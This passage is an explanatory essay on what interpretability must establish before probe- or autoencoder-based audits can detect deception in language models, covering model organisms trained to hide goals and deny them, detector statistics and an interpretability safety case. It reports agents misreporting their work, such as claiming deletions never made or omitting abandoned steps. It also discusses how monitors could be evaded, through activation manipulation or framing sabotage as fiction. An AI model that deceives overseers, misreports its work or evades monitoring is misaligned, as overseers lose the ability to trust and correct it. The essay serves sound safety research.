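# What interpretability must establish before audits of a model's internals can detect deception

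## What does an audit of a model's internals look for?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers that the user never sees. An internals-based audit uses those numbers or the model's weights, not just its outputs, to look for deception or hidden goals. This requires access to the model's internals, so the auditors are usually the developer's staff, outsiders the developer has let in, or researchers working on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They usually use a small detector that turns the intermediate numbers into a score, where a high score means the model is probably lying.

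The word "deception" covers several things, and a detector built for one of them can miss the others.

### Lies, strategic deception and hidden goals

A lie, or knowing falsehood, is a statement the model makes while believing it false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use this definition in *Did you lie?* and note that everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive. Honest errors, such as giving a wrong date that the model believes is correct, are not lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS* that a knowing falsehood can happen to be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

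*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief in testable terms, as what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Role-play complicates this definition. A model told that it is a staunch flat-earther will deny that the Earth is a globe, even though it says the opposite as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts that denial as a lie because the reader gets the same wrong information whatever the internal reason for it. Cooney and colleagues are stricter and count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it. Testers using different rules can label the same transcript differently, so a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on which rule they chose.

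Strategic deception means misleading someone in order to reach a goal, whether or not any single statement is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish it from simpler behaviour using a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the bluff is strategic, and the test is to change the target's state of mind and see whether the behaviour changes with it. An older survey, *AI Deception* (2023), used a broader definition and counted a model that repeats common misconceptions as deceptive, because it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than truth.

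A hidden goal is an objective that the model pursues but does not disclose. It is a lasting disposition rather than a statement, so the model can have it through any number of conversations without mentioning it.

A model can have each of these without the other two:

- **A lie alone.** Hollinsworth and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the Palaeolithic, which it answered with C in ten samples out of ten. When the prompt said that the answer key marked D, the model argued for D. By the test of what it says under no pressure, it was asserting something it believed false. Its written reasoning shows it going along with the user's cue, with no sign of a plan to mislead anyone or of a concealed objective.
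- **Strategic deception alone.** Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran models as agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user wanted, then abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the job complete and reported the additions only. Zhang and colleagues judge what the report discloses and not what the agent intended. If the omission served to protect the agent's eligibility, though, it was strategic deception, and a report of that kind can mislead with every sentence in it true.
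- **A hidden goal alone.** Cooney and colleagues think it likely possible to train a model that has a misaligned goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Asked about the goal, such a model says no, and the answer is false but sincere. A lie detector that stays silent is then working correctly, and an auditor who takes the silence to mean that there is no goal is wrong.

Most detectors in current research target lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading but true statements. Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a known, material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). Only falsification fits the definition of a lie.

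### Why the transcript may not settle the matter

Hollinsworth and colleagues also classify knowing falsehoods by what an observer needs to recognise them. A contextual falsehood contradicts something already in the transcript. For example, one of Zhang's agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, used up its query quota during an email clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Anyone with the log can see that the report is false and that the agent had the evidence to know it. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective. To recognise one, an observer has to know what the model answers when it isn't under pressure, or what its training taught it. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall in between, because an observer can safely assume that any competent model believes those facts.

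An introspective falsehood can have the same wording as a true statement. Al Zami and colleagues used a test set in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. They selected every reply that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases the model had shown elsewhere that it did know, and in 112 it did not.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to steer questions about graphics chips towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free users it behaved like the original model. On held-out questions it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. When interrogated about a hidden goal, it denied having one in all 92 enterprise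 conversations and all 90 free ones that counted. The prompts for the two groups differ in a single line. The enterprise denials are lies and the free-tier denials are true, but an auditor can't tell them apart by their wording, which is the basic reason for examining the model's internals.

Checks on outputs may also be insufficient for more general reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, argues that behavioural measures such as training on human feedback and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is under observation. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that a model that can tell when it is being tested could act helpfully during the test and differently after release. Reading a model's written reasoning helps today, but Hollinsworth and colleagues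 consider this check fragile because developers have repeatedly put training pressure on the reasoning by accident and models can do more and more without writing it out. Text-based checks can still perform well. On the benchmark that Al Zami and colleagues used, a language model reading the transcript was the best detector overall, though it failed when models denied having hazardous knowledge, where the text contains too little evidence.

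### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Auditors most often read activations from the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel. The stream starts as a vector for the token itself. In each layer, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and MLPs (blocks that work on one token at a time) read the stream and add their output to it. Because these components only add to the stream, a later one can use whatever an earlier one wrote, even if many layers separate them.

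In Qwen3.6-27B, the residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide and passes through 64 layers, so an answer of 100 tokens leaves about 33 million numbers to inspect. Some of these numbers jointly encode features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state, such as the language of the text or whether a sentence is a question. Auditors hope one such feature separates lies from honest statements.

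### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to look for that feature is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is a constant. To train a probe, researchers collect labelled examples, often the same statement produced once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. They run the model on each example and record h at a chosen layer and token. Then they adjust w and b, without changing the model, until deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise, which penalises confident wrong scores most. A cruder method subtracts the mean honest activation from the mean deceptive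 one and uses the difference as w. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. For one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, the probe consists of 5,120 weights and the constant b.

Researchers also have to decide where in a transcript to read the activations. Al Zami and colleagues average them over all the tokens of a reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues often append the question "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." for the model, and read the activations there. They then subtract the score that the same transcript gets with "No." in place of "Yes."

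A probe can only find what its training examples are labelled for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. For each token, it lists the active directions and their strengths. A person or another model then names a direction by looking at the texts that activate it, and an auditor can search those names for anything related to lying or concealment. *AuditBench* (2026), a test suite for auditing methods, lists SAEs alongside probes and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.

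### Fine-tuning and model organisms

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples. This changes the weights, so it can change the activations that a given text produces. Much of the work on lie detection saves compute by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. The Bird Labs adapter has rank 128. For a square matrix 5,120 wide, that means training about 1.3 million numbers instead of 26 million. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, removing it also removes any lie it instilled. Al Zami and colleagues use this as a control by running the same transcript through the model with and without the adapter. If a detector still separates lies from honest answers without the adapter, it is responding to the text rather than to the state of the model that lied.

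The Bird Labs model is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw for testing detection methods. Researchers need such models because, according to Cooney and colleagues, they lack examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable misaligned model. Cooney and colleagues start with a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it. They collect the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, have a second model tidy the answers, delete the prompt, and fine-tune on the remaining text. One model trained this way treats its user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine *je suis allée*, but when asked whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information.

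The training in denial matters because a model that confesses when asked would make a poor test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, describes an early exercise of this kind, in which one team trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward system and not to reveal that objective, and other teams tried to find it. Trained lies come from fine-tuning, while prompted lies come from a prompt that asks or pressures the model to lie. Prompted lies are much easier to produce in bulk, so researchers train most probes on them.

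### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a detector scores four lies at 9, 8, 7 and 4, and five honest answers at 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1. AUROC is the probability that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. The lie scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but an auditor needs one to decide which answers to flag. Three other measures depend on that threshold. Recall is the share of lies flagged, the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers flagged, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

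| Flag scores of at least | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of answers to everyday instructions, because in a real audit they would have no labelled lies to set it on. If those answers score high enough, the threshold lands above every lie. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe whose AUROC on the hazardous-knowledge denials was 0.936, but with a threshold set this way it flagged none of the 139 lies. Even when the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest answers from the same test set, none of the six detectors they checked caught half of the lies on any of four models.

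Strict thresholds matter because lies are presumably rare. A false-positive rate of 1% over a million honest answers means 10,000 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs with false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. AUROC also doesn't determine recall at a given false-positive rate. One detector from Hollinsworth and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 on two model organisms, but at a 2% false-positive rate it caught 17% of the lies from the first and 42% from the second.

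The deceptive agents in Zhang's study ran on Gemini, a closed model, so the researchers fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and applied the probe to its activations. This method suits contextual falsehoods, because the evidence is in the transcript and any capable model that reads it can detect the contradiction. It could not tell a true Bird Labs denial from a false one in the same words, because the difference is inside the model that wrote them.

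## What has to be true for such an audit to work?

An audit of a model's internals ends in a verdict that the model is or is not deceptive. Reaching that verdict from a detector's score takes several inferences, each of which depends on an assumption about the model, the detector or the training data. If any of these assumptions is false, the verdict can be wrong.

### The claims behind a verdict

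Suppose an auditor wants to show from the Bird Labs model's activations that its denials to enterprise customers are lies.

The model's internals have to differ between when it deceives and when it is honest. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may have learned to give the answer automatically, without representing it as false. In either case, there is no internal sign of lying for a lie detector to pick up, so the model passes the audit even though it misinforms its users.

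The difference between lies and honest answers also has to appear in the activations the detector reads, in a form it can use. A linear probe reads only one layer, at tokens the researcher chose. If the difference appears only at other tokens, or in a pattern that no weighted sum separates, lies and honest answers get similar scores. Auditors who have labelled lies will see this failure when they test the probe on them.

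A probe can score well on a test without having learned to detect lies. If the auditor labels the enterprise denials as lies and the free-tier denials as honest, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting the line in the prompt that marks the user as an enterprise customer. It would then raise false alarms on honest answers to enterprise customers and miss lies told to anyone else. More test data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Anomaly-based monitoring, which Barez and colleagues describe, avoids labels by taking activations during normal behaviour as a baseline and flagging outliers. But it can flag honest text that is merely unusual, and it can miss the lies of a model that lies routinely, because the baseline will include them.

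Auditors rarely have confirmed lies from the model they are auditing. They build the detector on other material, such as prompted lies or model organisms, and assume that a high score means the same thing in the audited model. If fine-tuning has moved the representation the detector reads to a different direction, the detector misses the lies. If fine-tuning has shifted all the scores, the old threshold may flag everything or nothing. Auditors can't take it for granted that scores keep their meaning, because Cooney and colleagues saw detectors that did well on prompted lies do much worse on lies that models were trained to tell.

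The state also has to be active on the inputs the auditor tries. An auditor who spoke to the Bird Labs model only as a free user would hear only true denials, so a perfect lie detector would flag none of them. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model has nothing to hide.

Some uses also need evidence that the model acts on the state the detector reads. A developer who wants to stop a model from lying by removing a feature needs this evidence, because a model that doesn't use the feature will go on lying without it. Anyone who argues that a model cannot do harm unless a certain feature is active needs it too, because if the model can produce the same behaviour without that feature, it can do harm that the monitor doesn't detect.

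An auditor needs a signal that appears only with deception to conclude that a model is deceptive. Ruling deception out requires a signal that appears whenever the model deceives, and a signal can have one of these properties without the other. A signal that is merely more common when the model deceives can still give the auditor a lead to investigate.

| What has to hold | To find a lead | To conclude that the model is deceptive | To conclude that it is not |
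|---|---|---|---|
| The model's state differs when it deceives | Sometimes | In the case at hand | For every kind of deception feared |
| The detector can read the difference | Better than chance | With very few false alarms | With very few misses |
| The labels pick out deception | A correlate will do | Yes | A correlate will do only if it accompanies every deception |
| The detector carries over to the audited model | In part | Yes, including the threshold | Yes, including the threshold |
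| The state is active on the audited inputs | At least once | At least once | In every situation where the model would deceive |
| The model acts on the state | Not needed | Needed only to explain what the model did | Needed if "no feature" is supposed to imply "no harm" |

Auditors' access also limits which of these claims they can check. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can verify, distinguishes grey-box access, which includes activations and gradients, from white-box access, which includes the full weights, the training data and the training process. An outsider with grey-box access can run a probe but can't fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether the probe still works, because that requires the weights. *Position* calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim. A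 claim that deception is absent is fragile for the second reason if it relies on a probe tested only on prompted lies, even if the probe did well in those tests.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, auditors combine a detector's moderate signal with other techniques to find undesired goals. The detector is useful even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The argument for settling for this is that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, supports the same modest use, noting that even shallow, correlation-based descriptions of a model's internals could signal concerning cognition.

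Under the strong hope, detectors support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not it is being honest. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They want such claims because the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, to follow a coherent strategy across them without being caught. A single dangerous action is hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also held a misaligned goal would be a stronger sign that it will try again.

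Researchers can test the weak hope by building a model that pursues a hidden goal and seeing whether the detector helps them catch it. To test the strong hope, they have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test the detector only on lies that some method has already exposed. If those lies are also easier for other methods to detect, the measured recall will overstate the share of lies the detector would catch among those that nobody can expose yet.

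Cooney and colleagues also sketch the full argument that the strong hope would require. It starts with a game in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to catch them at an acceptable false-positive rate. The game measures the false-negative rate, which is the share of lies missed, and applying that rate to a deployed model requires further assumptions. One is that models don't behave strategically during the game. A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector, lie in easily detectable ways during the test, and save subtler methods for deployment. Another is that the red team puts at least as much pressure on the detector as real training does. Red teams have far less computing power and data than frontier developers, so they may never produce the hardest cases.

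If either assumption fails, the measured recall is again too high. The errors don't cancel out, because they all make an absence claim look safer than it is. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current method comes close to fulfilling the strong hope, but they still think the weak one is realistic.

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

A calculation shows how much the recall figure matters. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of models are deceptive, and that an auditor takes one reading from each model with a detector that has 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. With prior probability p, recall r and false-positive rate f, Bayes' rule gives

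P(deceptive | alarm) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

P(deceptive | silence) = p·(1 − r) / (p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

If 100 out of 10,000 models are deceptive, and the detector flags 94 of them and 297 of the other 9,900, then a flag raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 1% to 94/391, or about 24%. The unflagged models include 6 that are deceptive and 9,603 that are not, so the probability for an unflagged model falls to about 0.06%.

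An alarm from this detector therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't establish deception, since three out of four flagged models are not deceptive. The absence of an alarm is less reassuring than the 94% recall suggests, because that figure was measured on test lies, and recall on the deception that the auditor fears may be much lower. If it is 30%, the detector misses 70 of the 100 deceptive models, and the probability that an unflagged model is deceptive is 70/9,673, or about 0.7%, which is barely different from the auditor's estimate before the audit. An alarm would remain more informative, since it would still raise the probability to about 9%.

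The weak hope can therefore hold despite poor transfer, but the strong hope cannot. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by r/f, and silence divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − r). When recall drops from 94% to 30%, the first factor falls from 31 to 10 and the second from 16 to 1.4.

The audit's conclusion also depends on the prior probability that the model is deceptive. If the prior is 1%, the claim that the model is honest with 95% probability is already true before the audit begins. If the prior is 50% and the same detector detects nothing, the probability of deception falls to about 6% with a recall of 94%, which just misses the 95% standard, and to 42% with a recall of 30%. If an auditor reports only the final probability, that number may mostly reflect the prior.

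Taking more readings of the same model does not make up for kinds of deception that the detector misses. If the readings were independent, ten silent ones at 94% recall would bring the probability of deception below one in a trillion, but they share the same detector and the same weights, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 70 of the 100 deceptive models tell the kind of lie that the detector was built for, and the other 30 mislead only by leaving things out, which sets it off no more often than honest text does. One silent reading then leaves the probability of deception at about 0.35%. A thousand would leave it at 0.30%, because they all but rule out the 70 lying models but provide no evidence against the other 30.

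More readings also mean more false alarms. If each answer from an honest model independently has a 3% chance of setting off the detector, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 answers is 95%. An auditor therefore needs a rule for turning many scores into one verdict about the model, and has to measure that rule's error rates because the error rates for single answers don't determine them.

### Grosse's safety case

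A claim that a model is free of deception would have to hold up in a document such as a safety case. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched one based on interpretability in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's risk scale for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. The sketches are hypothetical examples, not company policy, and Grosse writes that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

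The developer in the sketch first trains a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, to get a dictionary of features. It identifies the features connected with deception, malign planning and harmful intent, and monitors them while the model is in use. It also steers features to test whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is deployed rather than being tested. To check the whole method, a red team builds misaligned model organisms that try to misbehave in a specific context without triggering the monitoring. The developer also avoids training the model against the features that the safety case relies on, since that could teach the model to hide what those features measure.

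The most important features are those "of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* quotes the rule for them: if they activate "more than a handful of times in deployment", the developer discontinues the model and goes back to a weaker one. To support this rule, a feature must almost never fire on harmless text, or the developer would have to withdraw a safe model. It must also fire whenever the model attempts serious sabotage, and the developer must be able to find and identify it before any such attempt. Features of medium concern are problematic only in some contexts. A deception feature, for example, may fire harmlessly when a user asks the model to play a dishonest character, so its activation only calls for a closer look.

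The central claim of the case is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering the monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. This implies that the known features are necessary for sabotage. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Grosse's post objected that the evidence is too weak to support this claim. As the commenter read the sketch, the evidence comes from ablation. If removing a feature from a model organism stops its dangerous behaviour, this shows only that this organism needed the feature for that behaviour. A different model could produce sabotage through another combination of features, a feature that the dictionary missed, or a mechanism that features don't describe well. The commenter also expected this evidence to weaken over time, because more intelligent systems will have more ways to cause sabotage.

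A commenter in the same discussion described a finding that would be convincing. Researchers would have to find, with very little tuning on the test cases, a single feature that was necessary for every case of misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. The commenter would then be more than 80% confident that monitoring this feature would catch any particular attempt in deployment. Combined with a shutdown, that would cut the risk more than fivefold. The commenter doubted that such a feature would turn up. Even if one did, the model organisms might have coordinated to route their misbehaviour through it during testing, though that would be hard for a model at this level.

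Using only three organisms, as in the sketch, is also a problem. Another commenter guessed that even after three successes, the monitoring would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing completely in deployment. A detector that catches only 37% of misaligned models will still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To rule out a recall below 95% with 95% confidence, a developer would need 59 successes out of 59 on organisms that represent the models it is worried about, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

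The sketch also assumes that the model can't manipulate its own activations to avoid the monitor. Grosse considers that ability well beyond what is plausible for a model that has had no training signal for it, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption. A commenter proposed a test that developers could run now, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers had found. Developers would ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating the feature as little as possible, and see whether larger models do better at this.

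The case also depends on the developer's staff, however good the detector is. As one of the commenters pointed out, they have to recognise egregious behaviour when they read a flagged session and stop it before it leads to harm.

### How to find a feature that almost never fires

Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automatic methods for naming a feature need examples of it firing. Yet the rollback rule requires the feature to be almost absent from normal use. If the developer tolerates five activations per trillion tokens, ten billion tokens of the same traffic would contain 0.05 activations on average, so an autoencoder trained on them would almost certainly have no example to learn from.

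The developer therefore has to look outside normal use, and Goldowsky-Dill goes through the options:

- It can learn the features on the base model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the finished one.
- It can run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that something else wrote, and collect the activations. The model is then reading about a harmful plan, which may not put it in the same state as carrying one out.
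- It can tell the model to behave badly. Goldowsky-Dill thinks this can't be enough for features of high concern, because a model fit for release should refuse to take catastrophic actions even on request.
- It can perturb the model's activations until it misbehaves, but it is unclear how to apply features learned on a perturbed model to the normal one.

All of these options depend on the feature transferring to the model's own behaviour in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers could gather enough evidence to consider the transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. He suggests working through specific cases, such as a scheming model that inserts a backdoor into the code of the server it runs on, or an overseer that colludes with the model it is supposed to monitor. For each case, researchers would explain how to learn a feature that fires in deployment only when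 the model behaves that way.

Features of medium concern are easier because the model shows them in harmless settings. For example, it lies when a user asks it to act as a shady car salesman or join a party game that involves bluffing. Researchers can test whether a deception feature learned in those settings also activates when the model assures a programmer that backdoored code is safe, as it might.

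A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem that may be unsolvable. It suggested raising the alarm only when the feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from fiction, but a model could then suppress the alarm during real sabotage by framing its plan as a story.

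A year after the sketches, Anthropic published a real safety case on misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and examined nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. He found that the usual plan of basing a case on the model's limited capability, its alignment, and outside control over it is inadequate for today's models. A deception detector would help with only some of the pathways in such a case.

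### Proving a negative

When an audit finds no deception, the value of that result depends on how good the search was. AISI argues that a red team's failure to break a system counts as evidence only if there are positive reasons to think the team was capable and well motivated. Similarly, an audit of a model's internals would need evidence that its tools would have found deception if it had been there.

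Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such reasons are probably out of reach. He was responding to a view he had once held, that interpretability is the way to highly reliable safeguards because faking its internal processes would be much harder for an AI than telling its overseers what they want to hear. Nanda accepted that testing a model's outputs has deep flaws, but he objected that people who stress those flaws often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard.

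Nanda noted that models can spread one feature over many neurons and that sparse autoencoders rebuild activations with some error, so an auditor can overlook or misread features. Researchers also have no ground truth about what a model is computing, so it is hard for them to know how much they have missed. Models seem to combine some clean, interpretable structure with a long tail of messy heuristics and special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but could not be sure. He asked whether an auditor would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception. A capable model might also learn to structure its computations so that the auditor's particular tools can't read them.

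Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to show it "tells us little". In the example above, poor recall leaves an alarm with much of its value as evidence, but removes nearly all the value of finding no alarm.

One possible way around the problem is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This would require an explanation complete enough to perform the model's tasks on its own. The explanation would also have to be free of hidden content, but one that reuses the exact values of the model's activations could carry over things nobody understands.

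Nanda had a high standard in mind, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from superintelligent systems. He expected no current method to meet it, whether the method works on internals or on outputs. He was not very confident in this forecast, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that human researchers would not. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so this reservation matters more than it did in 2025. It is a reason to expect better tools, but an auditor who needs a verdict today can't rely on them.

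He proposes instead treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes take little enough compute to run on all of a model's traffic, and when one fires it can trigger a check that takes more, such as having a language model read the written reasoning. A layer that misses many cases is still useful if it catches some that the others miss. By the end of the year his team had changed its own work to match. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods that researchers can test on measurable tasks with today's models. He cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being evaluated, where simple steering of activations worked better than complex methods.

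How an audit combines its checks determines which conclusions they support. Suppose an auditor adds a transcript reader with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate to the detector with 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the auditor acts only when both fire, the false-positive rate falls to 0.06%, and with a 1% prior, a double alarm means a 93% probability of deception. But the pair now misses a quarter of deceptive models, so the absence of a double alarm is weaker evidence of honesty than no alarm from the first detector alone. If the auditor investigates when either fires, the pair misses only 1.2% of deceptive models but raises false alarms on about 5% of honest ones. When a low-compute probe decides whether a more intensive check runs, both must fire before the auditor acts, so the system can never catch more deceptive models than the probe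 does.

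## Is deception encoded in a way that a linear probe can read?

A linear probe can detect deception only if some weighted sum of a layer's activations is higher when the model deceives than when it is honest. Researchers usually expect such a sum to exist because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strongest version of this hypothesis is false, and the weakest, though well supported, implies nothing about deception in particular.

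### The strong and the weak hypothesis

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute. Finding that sentiment is a direction in one model gives no assurance that deception is a direction in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in that model, definition of the feature and dataset.

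Whether a linear probe can read a feature may depend on how the feature is defined. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. In early experiments that Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Getting from a stone's owner to its colour also requires knowing whose turn it is. An auditor who labels deception by the wrong concept could likewise miss a state that a probe would read easily with different labels.

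The best-known counterexample to the strong form is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to add days to a date. A single direction can't represent that order, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. Lee and colleagues also list spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, concentric layers for a token's position in the text.

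The circle of days of the week may be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

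Neither result prevents a linear probe from recognising a single day, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. But no straight line in that plane separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days. A linear probe can therefore read some categories from a non-linear code but not others, and an auditor has to ask whether deception is one it can read.

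### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis combines two claims. Linear representation means that a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activations h gives the feature's strength zᵢ to within a small error. Probing relies on linear accessibility, whereas steering relies on linear representation because it adds a direction to the activations.

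The vector that reads a feature can differ from the one that writes it. Suppose a layer of two neurons writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) scores "cat" as 1 and "happy" as 0, so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy", even though the two features overlap.

When a model has more features than neurons, a linear probe can fail to detect deception even if the model represents it linearly. Suppose two neurons represent deception as (1, 0) and two harmless features as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and only one of the three is active at a time. The deception vector is the average of the other two, so any weighted sum gives it the average of their scores. At least one harmless feature therefore scores as high as deception or higher, and no threshold can separate deception from both. A non-linear rule that checks whether the second number is zero identifies deception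 every time.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many more neurons a layer needs when its features must be read linearly. Suppose the layer represents m features, of which at most k are active at once. With a non-linear decoder, a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. With a linear decoder, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k²·log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed for non-linear reading but roughly quadruples it for linear reading. A nearly identical limit applies when the probe only has to classify features as present or absent.

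For a fixed k, the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the layer's width, so limited width is no reason to doubt that deception could have a readable direction. The bound also applies to reading every feature at once, and a model could represent one important feature without overlap with the rest. But a probe's score is a sum over every feature active in the text, and each harmless feature that overlaps with the probe vector raises or lowers the score. Text that activates many such features can therefore cause a false alarm.

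### Why a lie is a hard case

Whether a model is lying depends on both what it believes and what it asserts. Let B be 1 if the model believes a claim and 0 if it believes the claim is false. Let A be 1 if it asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. The model lies when B and A differ, so lying is the exclusive-or of B and A.

Suppose the activations encode B and A as two directions and nothing else that bears on lying. Any linear probe then reduces to

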